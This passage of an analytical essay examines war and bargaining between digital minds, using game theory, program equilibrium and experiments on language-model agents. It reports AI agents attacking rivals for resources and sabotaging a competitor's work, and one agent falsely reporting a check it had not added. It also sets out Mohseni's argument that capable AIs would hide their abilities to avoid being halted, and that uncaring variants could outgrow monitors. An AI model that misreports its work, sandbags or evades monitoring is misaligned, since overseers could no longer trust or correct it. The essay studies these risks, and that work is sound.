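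The agents in these experiments were small networks that knew each other's rewards and could not talk. Later work on language models found that deals can fail simply because the proposer misses the plans that would help everyone. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a model play three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. One representative chose a plan from four options, and the plan took effect only if all three voted for it. Two of the plans benefited everyone, so a random choice would have put a good plan to the vote half the time. The model agreed on one of these plans in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The representatives did not have to agree on what was fair to reach a deal in these games.

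### Where such motives come from

Evolution can produce kindness and hostility together. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated small groups of early humans in which each person was either willing or unwilling to make sacrifices for the group, and either hostile or tolerant towards outsiders. Sacrifice left the person who made it worse off, and hostile people lost the benefits of dealing with other groups, so neither trait could spread on its own. The two traits could spread together because hostile people started wars, and groups with many members who were both hostile and self-sacrificing tended to win them and take over the losers' territory.

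The simulated populations tended to be either warlike, with many people who would die for their group, or peaceful, with many selfish people who tolerated outsiders. This shows how hostility to outsiders could have evolved alongside devotion to the group, but not that it did. If it did, a posthuman species could not assume that neighbours devoted to one another would be peaceful towards strangers.

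Digital minds might acquire similar motives in training. Macé and colleagues are particularly worried about training that rewards an agent for beating others rather than for doing well. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make a rival lose 3. If it is rewarded for its own score, it loses 1 by doing so. If it is rewarded for its lead over a single rival, it gains 2. If it is rewarded for its lead over the average of its rivals, it gains 0.5 when there are two rivals, gains nothing when there are three, and loses when there are more. By this reasoning, relative rewards encourage spite most when only a few parties compete.

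Spite could also spread because it frightens others into giving way, as when A's spite raised its minimum share from 50 to 60. This works only if others can see the spite, and Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection does not favour such motives when nobody can observe them. An AI system could also learn spite by imitating vengeful people, or develop it by applying a useful habit of punishment in the wrong situations. To prevent this, Macé and colleagues suggest rewarding absolute performance, removing contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and filtering vengeful examples out of the training data. They are not confident that these changes would work on a system whose goals had already gone wrong.

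Training teaches some agents to retaliate. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) examined language models that set prices in a simulated market. In four of nine runs, a model trained against a rival that undercut high prices learned to respond to price cuts by cutting its own price. This kind of punishment protects profits and is not spite, but an observer who saw only the price cuts could not easily tell the difference.

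### Tests of language models

Researchers have looked for spite, envy and punishment in existing AI systems. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) had eight language models choose how to share points with another model. One option gave the chooser 5 points and the other model 7, while another gave the chooser 4 and the other model 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose the second, which left them with 1 point fewer and the other model with 5 fewer. In the formula for spite, this choice implies a weight above 0.2. Llama 4 Maverick went further, accepting losses to impose large penalties on its rival.

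These choices are weak evidence of a lasting motive. The instructions described an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so a model might reasonably have concluded that the aim was to win. Claude partly justified its choice by noting that both models gained. A dislike of being behind would also explain the choice, and an agent with that motive might not want to harm a rival it was already beating.

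The evidence for costly punishment is stronger. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai et al., 2025) compared 4,068 simulated participants, run on four language models, with 1,017 people. Each participant watched someone divide 30 points with a stranger, and could give up as many as 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished more when the division was more unfair and less when punishing took more of their points. The models punished more often than people did. Their rate of punishment jumped when the division moved from 15–15 to 16–14, and stayed high for more unequal divisions.

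The models were also less sensitive to the price. This matters for war because Fearon's range exists only to the extent that the parties care about what they would lose by fighting. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two newer models that reason at length before answering, were more sensitive to the price than the other two. All four models are now old, so the study cannot show how current systems behave.

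Other hostile behaviour seems to come from the situation. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes agents that interfered with a rival's work, without being told to misbehave, when the rival's success lowered their own reward and an ordinary tool let them take the rival's place. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent for its energy in 83 per cent of trials when both were about to run out. The rate fell to 17 per cent when the instructions described the situation as a game. The other five models never attacked. The two rates match 5/6 and 1/6, so the number of trials was probably very small.

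Ali's voters showed no sign of spite. They approved all 37 proposals that helped every group, even though they could have blocked the others' gains. In each of the 83 cases where one group would have lost points under a proposal, that group's representative voted against it.

These tests don't reliably show what a model would do elsewhere. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that standard tests of preferences did not consistently predict how models behaved in games where private and common interests conflicted. Estimates from one such game did help predict behaviour in another. A model that appears spiteful when it divides points might therefore bargain normally, so it would be better to test bargaining directly.

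### Whether mild motives matter

Clifton thinks pure spite and complete refusal to settle, the cases in which no deal is possible, are unlikely. Moderate spite also looks manageable in the simple example, where a spite weight of 0.2 still leaves a bargaining range 13.3 wide.

But Clifton argues that milder motives make the other causes of war worse. In the earlier case, A made a safe offer because its chances of winning against a strong B (0.55) and a weak B (0.65) were so close. If both sides are spiteful, the safe offer is worth 65 − 55*s* to A, and the risky one, which only a weak B would accept, is worth 60 − 40*s* on average. As *s* rises, the safe offer loses value faster because a spiteful B demands more before it will accept peace, and A resents everything B receives. Once *s* passes one third, A makes the risky offer, which has an even chance of leading to war. If A had known B's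 strength, there would still have been a range of agreements 10 wide that both sides preferred to war.

Spite makes surprise attacks harder to prevent in the same way. In the earlier example where striking first brought only a small advantage, the range of divisions that would hold was 10 wide. With spite of weight *s*, the width is (10 − 30*s*)/(1 + *s*), so this range also disappears when *s* reaches one third. At that weight, each side would give up 1 unit of its own to make the other lose 3, a much weaker motive than caring only about the other's ruin.

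## Whether very different minds can verify and bind each other's promises

Spite and similar motives do the most harm when the parties already doubt each other's strength or promises. States can do little about these doubts, because nobody can look inside a foreign leader's head. Digital minds might have better options, such as handing over their code or sending copies of themselves for the other side to examine. Two of them could also jointly build a third agent able to enforce their treaty. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, suggest that computer systems could be much better than humans at making their inner workings legible, and also better at making *conditional commitments*, which are binding promises whose content depends on what the other party has promised.

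If they are right, advanced minds might fight less than states do, however much their values differ. But seeing another mind's code helps only those who can understand that code.

### Programs that read each other

In one prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses whether to cooperate. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

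The simplest program that works cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1. Other researchers found this solution in the 1980s, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022).

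If each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, the two must match to the last character. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program is enough to make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two civilisations that had never met would be very unlikely to write identical programs, so their programs would defect against each other even if both civilisations wanted to cooperate.

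*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program that can cooperate with programs that aren't copies of it. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If its logic proves only true statements, no program can exploit it by defecting.

Two such programs can both cooperate, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it does so itself. This follows from a result in logic called *Löb's theorem*. If a system of arithmetic can prove that *if* a statement has a proof, then the statement is true, the system can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's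 theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Both programs find that proof and cooperate.

A real program cannot search forever for proofs, but Critch showed that a version limited to proofs up to some length, such as a million characters, still cooperates with itself.

In another approach, a program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs happens to cooperate outright. All the others then copy it. If the probability is 0.1, this takes ten steps on average. A player who always defects against this program gets 4 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.3 on average, and would do better to cooperate and get 3.

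Oesterheld proved that programs using these different methods generally cooperate with one another. He also found an exception in PrudentBot, a variant of the proof-seeking program that cooperates only with programs that punish defectors, so that it can take advantage of those that cooperate with everyone. If PrudentBot requires its partner to defect against defectors at least 95 per cent of the time, and the simulating program does so only 90 per cent of the time, PrudentBot defects. It then gets 1.3 on average and the simulating program gets 0.9, whereas each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Both designers wanted the programs to cooperate, but one set a slightly stricter standard than the other's program could meet.

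None of these programs checks what the other player wants, so they would work as well for a paperclip maximiser as for a human. The more robust ones also don't depend on how the other program is written. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the proof-seeking programs look for proofs about each other's behaviour instead of comparing text. But each of these programs is only a few lines long, unlike a posthuman mind. The players also need to know that the code they see is the code that will run.

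### Showing strength without showing weakness

In the earlier example of hidden strength, a strong B went to war because A could not tell that B was strong. B could let inspectors in, but they might see more than B wants them to.

Di Giovanni and Clifton illustrate this with a country, B, that has a secret weak point. If B is strong, it can expect 50 from war. Suppose that anyone who measures B's strength also learns where its defences are thin, and that if A raided there, A would gain 5 and B would lose 10. A would not raid without this knowledge, because it would lose too much by attacking the wrong place. After an inspection, A could offer a strong B the 50 it would get from war and then raid it, leaving it with 40. A strong B therefore refuses inspection and fights, even though an inspection would have proved its strength.

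*Conditional disclosure* can solve this problem. Each side commits itself to a program, and the programs read each other before either side reveals a secret. B's program reveals everything, but only if A's program binds A to an agreed division and rules out a raid. A's program accepts those terms only if B's program reveals everything. They might agree that A gets 45 if B is strong and 85 if B is weak. A then gets 65 on average, compared with 60 from its risky offer. A strong B gets 55 instead of 50, and a weak B gets 15 instead of 10.

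Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that parties can use such programs to reach any achievable outcome that gives each party, based on what it knows about itself, at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it as severely as possible. The parties can choose programs that produce this outcome and leave no party able to gain by changing its own. These outcomes include ones that waste nothing on war. The result covers parties with secrets, unlike the theorem by Kalai and colleagues that Clifton used in his list of the causes of conflict.

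The result assumes that nobody can forge the evidence they reveal, that the programs are binding and readable, and that both sides trust a common source of random numbers. It also assumes that the parties start with the same estimate of how likely each possible opponent is, which is doubtful for minds that weigh evidence differently. It guarantees only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. There are usually many equilibria, and the parties still have to settle on one.

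The programs in the basic proof also recognise only their exact partners, so they are as fragile as the program that compares code. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore build another version, based on the simulating program, that can work with other designs but leaves its owner slightly open to exploitation. They acknowledge that no current human institution or AI system has the abilities the theory requires.

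Reading a mind's code to check its promises might also reveal its secrets. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest a secure box. Each agent puts a copy of itself inside, where the copies can read each other's full code but can report only what the programs would do. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's program has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside. Shulman's inspectors, who are reset to an earlier saved state after each visit, serve a similar purpose. Both sides would have to trust the box, but it could be much simpler than either mind.

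A jointly built enforcer would have a similar advantage, because two species that could not read each other's minds might still watch every stage of its construction and test it together. It would only need to detect and punish breaches of the treaty, not pursue either side's goals as the successor in a value merger would. The less skilled side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design, so it would have reason to insist on a simple machine.

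### Minds that are hard to read

Di Giovanni and Clifton warn that an AI system's commitments may be implicit in the many parameters of a neural network. They doubt that separately trained agents would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. Civilisations around different stars would share no developers, so this problem could be much worse for them.

A civilisation would be harder still to check. Whether it keeps a treaty for a thousand years may depend on billions of minds, on their politics and on events nobody has foreseen. There may be no summary of the civilisation that is both short enough for another to verify and accurate enough to rely on. Simulating the whole civilisation might take as many computers as it uses itself.

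The two sides could instead monitor only each other's actions. Inspectors can count warships without understanding the beings who built them, and Hanson's argument for trade with robots relied on this kind of monitoring. Very different minds could therefore still make treaties, but they would lose part of the advantage that digital minds seemed to have over states.

### Cooperation between minds that reason alike

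Minds that reason alike might cooperate without reading each other's code. Suppose each player in the dilemma above thinks that if it switched from cooperating to defecting, the other would switch too with probability *b*, because they reason the same way. Defecting then brings 1 with probability *b* and 4 otherwise, or 4 − 3*b* on average, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if *b* is above one third. Exact copies, for which *b* is close to 1, would cooperate. Two species that reasoned in unrelated ways would have a *b* close to zero and would defect, even if they had the same values.

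Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one player's choice does not cause the other's. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) avoids the dispute by analyzing what people would choose if they had to design agents to play for them. Each agent sees only a number indicating how much the two designs differ, and cooperates if the number is at or below its threshold. In a simple example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

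If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, its agent defects 20 per cent of the time, but the gap between the thresholds also makes the other agent defect 10 per cent of the time, and the player's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, the first agent cooperates only 25 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent, and their players get 2.25 and 1.25 respectively.

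The number helps only if it contains information. If it is always the same, the players are back in the ordinary dilemma and both defect. This could happen to two very different species if every measure showed them to be extremely different, whether or not they meant to cooperate. Neither could then use the number to tell a partner from a cheat.

The paper also tests the idea with small neural networks playing a more complicated version of the dilemma. The researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and to do as well as it could against random opponents. They then trained pairs of networks against each other. In 26 of 28 runs, the pair learned to cooperate at least partly. The average score was −2.77, on a scale where full cooperation scores −1 and full defection −5. Without the first stage, the networks generally ended up defecting.

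In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing like and unlike minds. They told nine language models how similar their partner in a prisoner's dilemma was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent and never above that.

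The models were poor judges of whether a score meant anything. When the researchers said the score came from comparing dice rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated it as noise. Even these two sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100 per cent, one about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds.

Kundu and colleagues then paired five of the models and gave them similarity scores based on their actual answers to test questions. When the questions were about morality or personality, the models achieved about 72 per cent of the best possible joint result. When the questions came from a very difficult exam, on which their answers differed much more, the models nearly always defected. The models also tended to overrate their similarity when they judged it themselves after reading each other's explanations.

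So these models responded to the label "similar", whether or not it accurately predicted what the partner would do. Posthumans who did the same would be easy to deceive. The experiment can't show how very unlike minds would behave, because developers train all such models on large amounts of human writing. Most of the comparisons also had similarity scores above 60 per cent.

### Binding oneself to too much

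The robot fleets fought because their orders were incompatible, and better promises would not have helped them. To see how likely such a war can be, suppose A and B dispute planets worth 100. They are equally strong, so each has an even chance of winning a war, but each would lose 30 by fighting. War is therefore worth 50 − 30 = 20 to each. Each binds itself to demand either 70 or 30 before it knows which the other has chosen.

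| | B demands 70 | B demands 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 70 | War: 20 each | A 70, B 30 |
| A demands 30 | A 30, B 70 | 50 each |

Let *p* be the probability that the other side demands 70. Demanding 70 is then worth 70 − 50*p*, and demanding 30 is worth 50 − 20*p*, so the larger demand is better only when *p* is below two thirds. In the only equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each demands 70 two thirds of the time. They go to war 44 per cent of the time, and each expects about 36.7, although each would get 50 if both demanded 30.

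A stronger ability to make binding commitments can also start a race to commit first. If A and B are dividing 100, and A proves that it has bound itself to demand 70 before B has committed to anything, B can only choose between 30 and a war worth 20 to it, so it gives way. B would like to do the same to A. If both hurry, each may bind itself to demand 70 before it hears from the other, and both demands can't be met.

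*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers more flexible commitments. One example is a program that demands everything if it can prove the other side would give way, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Two copies of this program could split the planets evenly. But if one side insists on at least 50 per cent and the other on at least 70, they fight.

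His model divides bargaining into two phases. In the first, each agent decides which commitments to make and when, and how much to find out about the other agent's commitments. An agent may bind itself only partly, for instance by leaving its later decisions to a successor. The second phase begins once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. The programs then exchange offers until they agree or lock in incompatible demands.

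DiGiovanni leaves out private information and unreliable promises, but the agents may still guess wrong in the first phase, as the fleets' governments did, so he does not assume they will reach an equilibrium.

An agent may even gain by refusing to listen. If A shows that it has switched off its receivers, B has less reason to rush to demand 70, because A will not learn of the demand and so cannot give way to it. But B may switch off its receivers too, and then each may commit without knowing what the other has done. The model shows how such conflicts could arise, but does not estimate how common they would be.

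Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021) proposed a partial remedy they call a *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if the parties can be sure of this without predicting how their negotiators will bargain.

Agreeing to make war less destructive can leave both sides worse off. Suppose A and B agree that if their demands clash, they will fight a limited war in which each loses 15 instead of 30. Each then gets 35 from a clash. Demanding 70 now gives each side more than demanding less, whatever the other does, so both always demand 70 and get 35, slightly less than the 36.7 each expected before the agreement.

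To avoid this, each side could send a negotiator that dislikes the limited war as much as it would have disliked the full one. The negotiators would make the same demands as before and clash just as often, but each clash would do less damage. Each side's average payoff would rise to about 43.3. Both sides do better whenever there would have been a full war, and nothing changes otherwise, so nobody needs to know how the negotiators choose their demands.

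Each side needs to know that the other's negotiator has this unusual dislike. If B secretly sent an ordinary negotiator that always demanded 70, B would get 46.7 on average and A only 33.3. DiGiovanni thinks safe Pareto improvements are among the most promising ways to prevent conflict between AI systems. But very different minds might find it hard to check each other's negotiators, so the remedy may be least reliable between them.

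### Promises between current AI agents

Some experiments have let AI agents make and break promises. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six language models play a board game in which a player gives up a chip of a square's colour to move onto it. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help to reach the goal. Each model played against a copy of itself on 80 boards.

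In one version of the game, players could promise to pay for some of each other's steps, but nothing forced them to do so. On average, they failed to make 32 per cent of the promised payments. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B, a small model. Some players may have run out of chips, so not every failure was necessarily deliberate.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. When software enforced the contract automatically, the average joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games, compared with 61 per cent without a contract.

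When another model had to decide from the negotiation transcript what the players had agreed, both players reached the goal in only 46 per cent of games. The contracts covered about as many squares as before, but players with these looser agreements made fewer of the extra trades they still needed. On boards where one player could finish alone, the automatically enforced contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's score.

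These results support Hanson's case for contracts, but the researchers provided the enforcement, so the agents did not have to read each other's code or build an enforcer that both trusted.

Agents that want the same result can also fail to keep their promises. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of AI agents 652 programming tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. They succeeded only if their combined changes passed the tests for both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent doing both jobs. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

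Sending messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise their success rate. In one case the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values the code should use. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and attributed 42 per cent to agents ignoring what their partner had clearly told them, 32 per cent to broken or uncheckable promises, and the rest to poor communication. One agent promised to add a check to the code and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the combined program. Its partner could not have known, because neither agent could see the other's copy. In the successful runs, agents tended to make specific promises about, for example, which lines each would edit.

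Even copies of the same model can misunderstand each other. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) describes a test in which two agents have to find their way through a maze, each with a map that hides half of the squares. In one exchange, two copies of Grok 3 failed to establish which square a pair of coordinates referred to. Most of the agents in these experiments on promises and teamwork worked with copies of themselves, and all of them shared a human language. Two posthuman species might have neither advantage, so it is hard to infer from these results how well they would keep their promises.

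## What happens when one side is stronger or growing faster

Even if two parties can check each other's promises, they may have no reason to keep their own. A party so strong that nobody can punish it loses nothing by breaking its word, and a party that is growing quickly may soon be that strong.

Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined a species of rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them feel their resentment. He thought humans should treat these creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them nothing in justice. The creatures would own things only as long as humans let them. Hume argued that property rules exist because they are useful to the people who follow them, and humans would gain nothing by following them with such weak creatures. He thought humans are in this position with animals,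 and that Europeans had too readily imagined they were in it with American Indians.

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), bases morality on mutual advantage. When everyone pursues only their own interest, as in the prisoner's dilemma, they may all end up worse off than they need to be, so it is rational for them to agree on limits. But such an agreement excludes anyone with nothing to offer, and Gauthier accepts that this includes animals and some severely disabled people.

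He does bar the strong from bringing to the bargain anything they gained by leaving others worse off than if the two sides had never met. One reason is that people forced into a bad bargain would not keep it willingly, but this matters little to a party strong enough to compel obedience.

Mutual advantage can still protect the weak indirectly. Suppose two strong parties each gain 2 a year by trading with each other, and each refuses to trade with anyone who does not give 0.5 a year to a weak third party. Each does better by giving the 0.5 and keeping 1.5 than by losing the trade. But they could also trade without this condition and keep the full 2. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the complaint that mutual advantage can never protect the vulnerable from the complaint that it does not guarantee their protection. The example helps show that the first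 is wrong and the second is right.

### Attacking a rival before it grows

A party that is still strong may attack because it expects to become weak. Suppose A and B share the energy of a star, worth 100 in each of three periods. If they fight, the winner takes all the energy from then on, and each side loses 10. B has a 0.5 chance of winning now, but because A is growing, B's chance will be only 0.1 from the second period.

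If B fights now, it can expect half of 300, less 10, or 140. To prevent a war, A can offer B the whole 100 from the first period and part of the later 200. But once A has grown, it could expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 from a war, so B cannot believe any promise that would leave A with less. B can therefore count on at most 30 from the later periods, or 130 in all, which is less than the 140 it can expect from fighting now, so it attacks. Each side can expect 140 from the war, although an equal division would have given each 150.

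Powell's general condition is that such wars happen when the amount the growing side can secure by fighting rises by more than a war would destroy. Here A's amount rises by 30, from 140 to 170, while war destroys 20. If B's later chance of winning were 0.2, A's amount would rise only to 150. A could then believably promise B 50 later, and B would prefer 150 in peace to 140 in war.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If B's chance fell to 0.3 in the second period and to 0.1 only in the third, A could promise it 70 from the last two periods, and B would again keep the peace. Goldstein's proposal to limit how fast AI capabilities grow would help in this way, even if AI systems eventually became just as powerful.

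A concession can also shift power suddenly. Fearon found that if each piece of territory changes the odds of victory only slightly, a threatened state will give way little by little and never fight. Powell points out that some pieces, such as a mountain pass, matter much more than others. But in his model, if war would destroy a tenth of what is in dispute, war is certain only if handing over the pass would raise the other side's chance of winning by at least about 11 percentage points.

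In these models, the declining side attacks and the growing side does better by waiting. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object that Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they entered the Second World War. They also note that earlier models do not account for how a state's growth depends on the international economy. A rising state might attack if it expected others to cut off the trade it needed to keep growing.

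### Halting a rival, and hiding from one

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, considers how shifting power affects humans who can still halt AI development. They will halt it if they expect their later deal with a stronger AI to be worse than the one they have now. Both sides may lose if they do, because the stronger AI could have produced enough to make everyone better off if humans could rely on getting their share.

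Making an AI care about humans would not necessarily solve the problem. Mohseni measures care as the weight, from 0 to 1, that an AI gives to human welfare relative to its own goal. In a numerical example, humans wastefully halted development in 65 per cent of the possible later situations when this weight was 0, and in 86 per cent when it was 0.8. The share rose because an AI with a weight of 0.8 already treated humans so well that they had more to lose by letting it grow. The wasteful halts disappeared only when the weight was above 0.995.

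A growing party also has a reason to look weaker than it is. Suppose that continued development is worth 10 to an AI, and that tests catch a system hiding its abilities 40 per cent of the time. The AI then gains by hiding them if it gives up less than 6 to do so. Mohseni proves that under these conditions, if very capable systems are not too common, capable AIs will hide their abilities whether or not they care about humans. Catching an AI hiding its abilities would therefore not show that it was hostile. The result suggests that humans should not decide whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone, since that rewards concealment.

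### Better than war but worse than never meeting

Even if the two sides avoid war, the weaker one may lose most of what it had. Suppose B held all the planets of the third star, worth 100, before A arrived. A would win a war with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 80 to A and nothing to B, so they can settle on any division that gives A at least 80. Settling avoids the losses from fighting, but B keeps at most 20.

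A bargain guarantees a party only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if no deal were reached, and a strong neighbour can push that point far below what the party had on its own. Mohseni therefore uses *mutualism*, the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners, only for cases in which each side does better than it would without the other. People who expect humans and AI to prosper together because they need each other are hoping for mutualism, and avoiding war is not enough to achieve it.

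In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share *x*, their welfare is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 0.632. If AI raises *s* to 3, a third of the resources gives humans the same welfare, so they gain from the relationship only if they get more than that.

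How much an indifferent AI will give humans depends on how much it could produce alone. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. It gains from working with humans only if it keeps more than *θ* of the resources, so humans can get at most 1 − *θ*. An AI that could produce half its output alone would still gain if it gave humans 40 per cent, which is more than the third they need. An AI that could produce 80 per cent alone would never give them more than 20 per cent.

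Mohseni proves that exchange can make both sides better off only if *θ* is below 1 − *m*. Here *m* is the larger of two shares, the one that makes humans as well off as before and the one that keeps their labour and institutions going. If these shares are a third and a twentieth, *m* is a third and *θ* has to be below two thirds. The AI's productivity does not appear in this condition, because an AI that makes a thousand times as much from each unit of resources gains a thousand times as much from human help but could also make a thousand times as much without it.

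Humans may do badly even if the AI depends on them completely. Suppose they would lose half their welfare if talks failed, and the AI can dictate the terms. It will offer them just enough to leave them with half their earlier welfare, and they will accept. Mohseni ran a computer model with 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62 per cent of them, some division would have made both sides better off, but humans and an indifferent AI agreed on one in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for the assumptions and are not estimates of what will happen.

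### Being needed and being dangerous

A weaker party has *leverage* if it can withhold something the stronger one needs or cause it losses. In Mohseni's model, the two kinds of leverage add up. Let *γ* be the share of its full output that the AI would lose in a conflict with humans. An indifferent AI will leave humans better off than before only if 1 − *θ* + *γ* is larger than the share they need.

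If the AI no longer needs humans, they can protect themselves only if they are able to destroy more than a third of its output. An ability to destroy 10 units would threaten half the output of an AI that produced 20 units, but only 1 per cent of the output of one that produced 1,000. To keep protecting humans, the threat would have to grow with the AI's output. Even a threat that worked would not make the relationship mutualism, because the AI would do better if humans did not exist.

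Even if comparative advantage keeps humans useful, as many people expect, it need not earn them enough to live on. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a tax lawyer hires an accountant although she could do the work faster herself, but she pays only what the accountant's time is worth to her. Mohseni finds that if several AIs competed for human partners, they would bid the price up only to 1 − *θ*. The price would still fall to zero once the AIs could do everything themselves, because *θ* would then be 1.

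An AI's need for humans does not help people who can be replaced by other people. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they will undercut one another until the group that sells gets no more than it would have without a deal. A group that controls the only supply of computer chips would do much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays better off than before, even if the AI gives its welfare no weight, until the AI can produce 92 per cent of its output alone. The other 95 per cent need the AI to give their welfare a weight of 0.81 even when it can produce only half its output alone, because the example gives them less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they were in the same position as the 5 per cent, they would not need the AI to give their welfare any weight at that point.

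Some partnerships have ended when one partner became dispensable. Almost all complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria and provide energy and other services. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do what it still needed the mitochondrion for. In the United States, the number of working horses and mules collapsed after farmers bought tractors and motor vehicles.

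Very unequal partnerships can also last. Mitochondria persist in human cells, but most of their genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, which gives the host control over them. Farm animals survive in large numbers because people control their breeding. Mohseni argues that humans who survived on such terms would be the domesticated partner, which is not what people who hope for mutualism want. These cases illustrate the model but don't show that AI will follow the same course, because mitochondria and horses could not bargain, own property or see the change coming. Many people now keep horses for pleasure, so the animals' survival depends partly on human affection.

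### How much the strong would have to care

Once humans have no leverage, they can stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Let *α* be the weight the AI gives to human welfare, which Mohseni calls its *alignment*, and 1 − *α* the weight it gives to its own goal. Let *κ* be its capability, meaning how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources. Suppose humans need a third of the resources. If the AI leaves them that third, their welfare is 0.632 and the AI achieves *κ*/3 less of its goal. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if 0.632*α* is more than (1 − *α*)*κ*/3.

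This requires an *α* above 0.35 at a capability of 1 and above 0.98 at a capability of 100. These lower bounds apply however the two sides bargain. If the AI could dictate the terms, the required weights would be about 0.48 and 0.99. The exact numbers depend on the units the model uses for welfare and output, so only the trend towards 1 means much.

The trend depends on Mohseni's unproven premise of insatiable goals, which is that as an AI becomes more capable, another unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to its value to humans. A machine that wanted only a fixed number of paperclips and was content with its count would not fit the premise and would not need near-perfect alignment. In the computer search, when the AI was independent, powerful and dangerous to humans, the typical required weight was 0.98 if its goals grew with its capability and 0.51 if they did not.

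Mohseni also assumes, rather than proves, that humans will lose their leverage. In the model, as AI becomes more capable, it needs humans less, humans can do it less damage relative to its output, and its bargaining power grows. But new kinds of work that only humans can do might keep appearing, and exchange could then continue to benefit both sides. Mohseni proves only that if human leverage disappears, an indifferent AI will not keep humans as well off as before, however peaceful the relationship is.

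### Whether caring minds would be outgrown

Even if the first powerful AIs care about humans, that care may not last. An AI that gives resources to humans has fewer left to build copies of itself. Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Under that assumption, an AI that gives nothing is a serious threat to AIs that give, just as settlers who ignored a treaty could outnumber those who honored it.

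Suppose a caring variant gives humans 20 per cent of its resources and an uncaring variant gives them nothing. Monitors catch the uncaring variant half the time and take 30 per cent of its resources when they do. Its average loss is 15 per cent, less than the 20 per cent that the caring variant gives away, so the uncaring variant spreads. If the monitors took 50 per cent, the average loss would be 25 per cent and the uncaring variant would die out. In general, less aligned variants spread when the chance of detection times the penalty is below the share that aligned variants give away.

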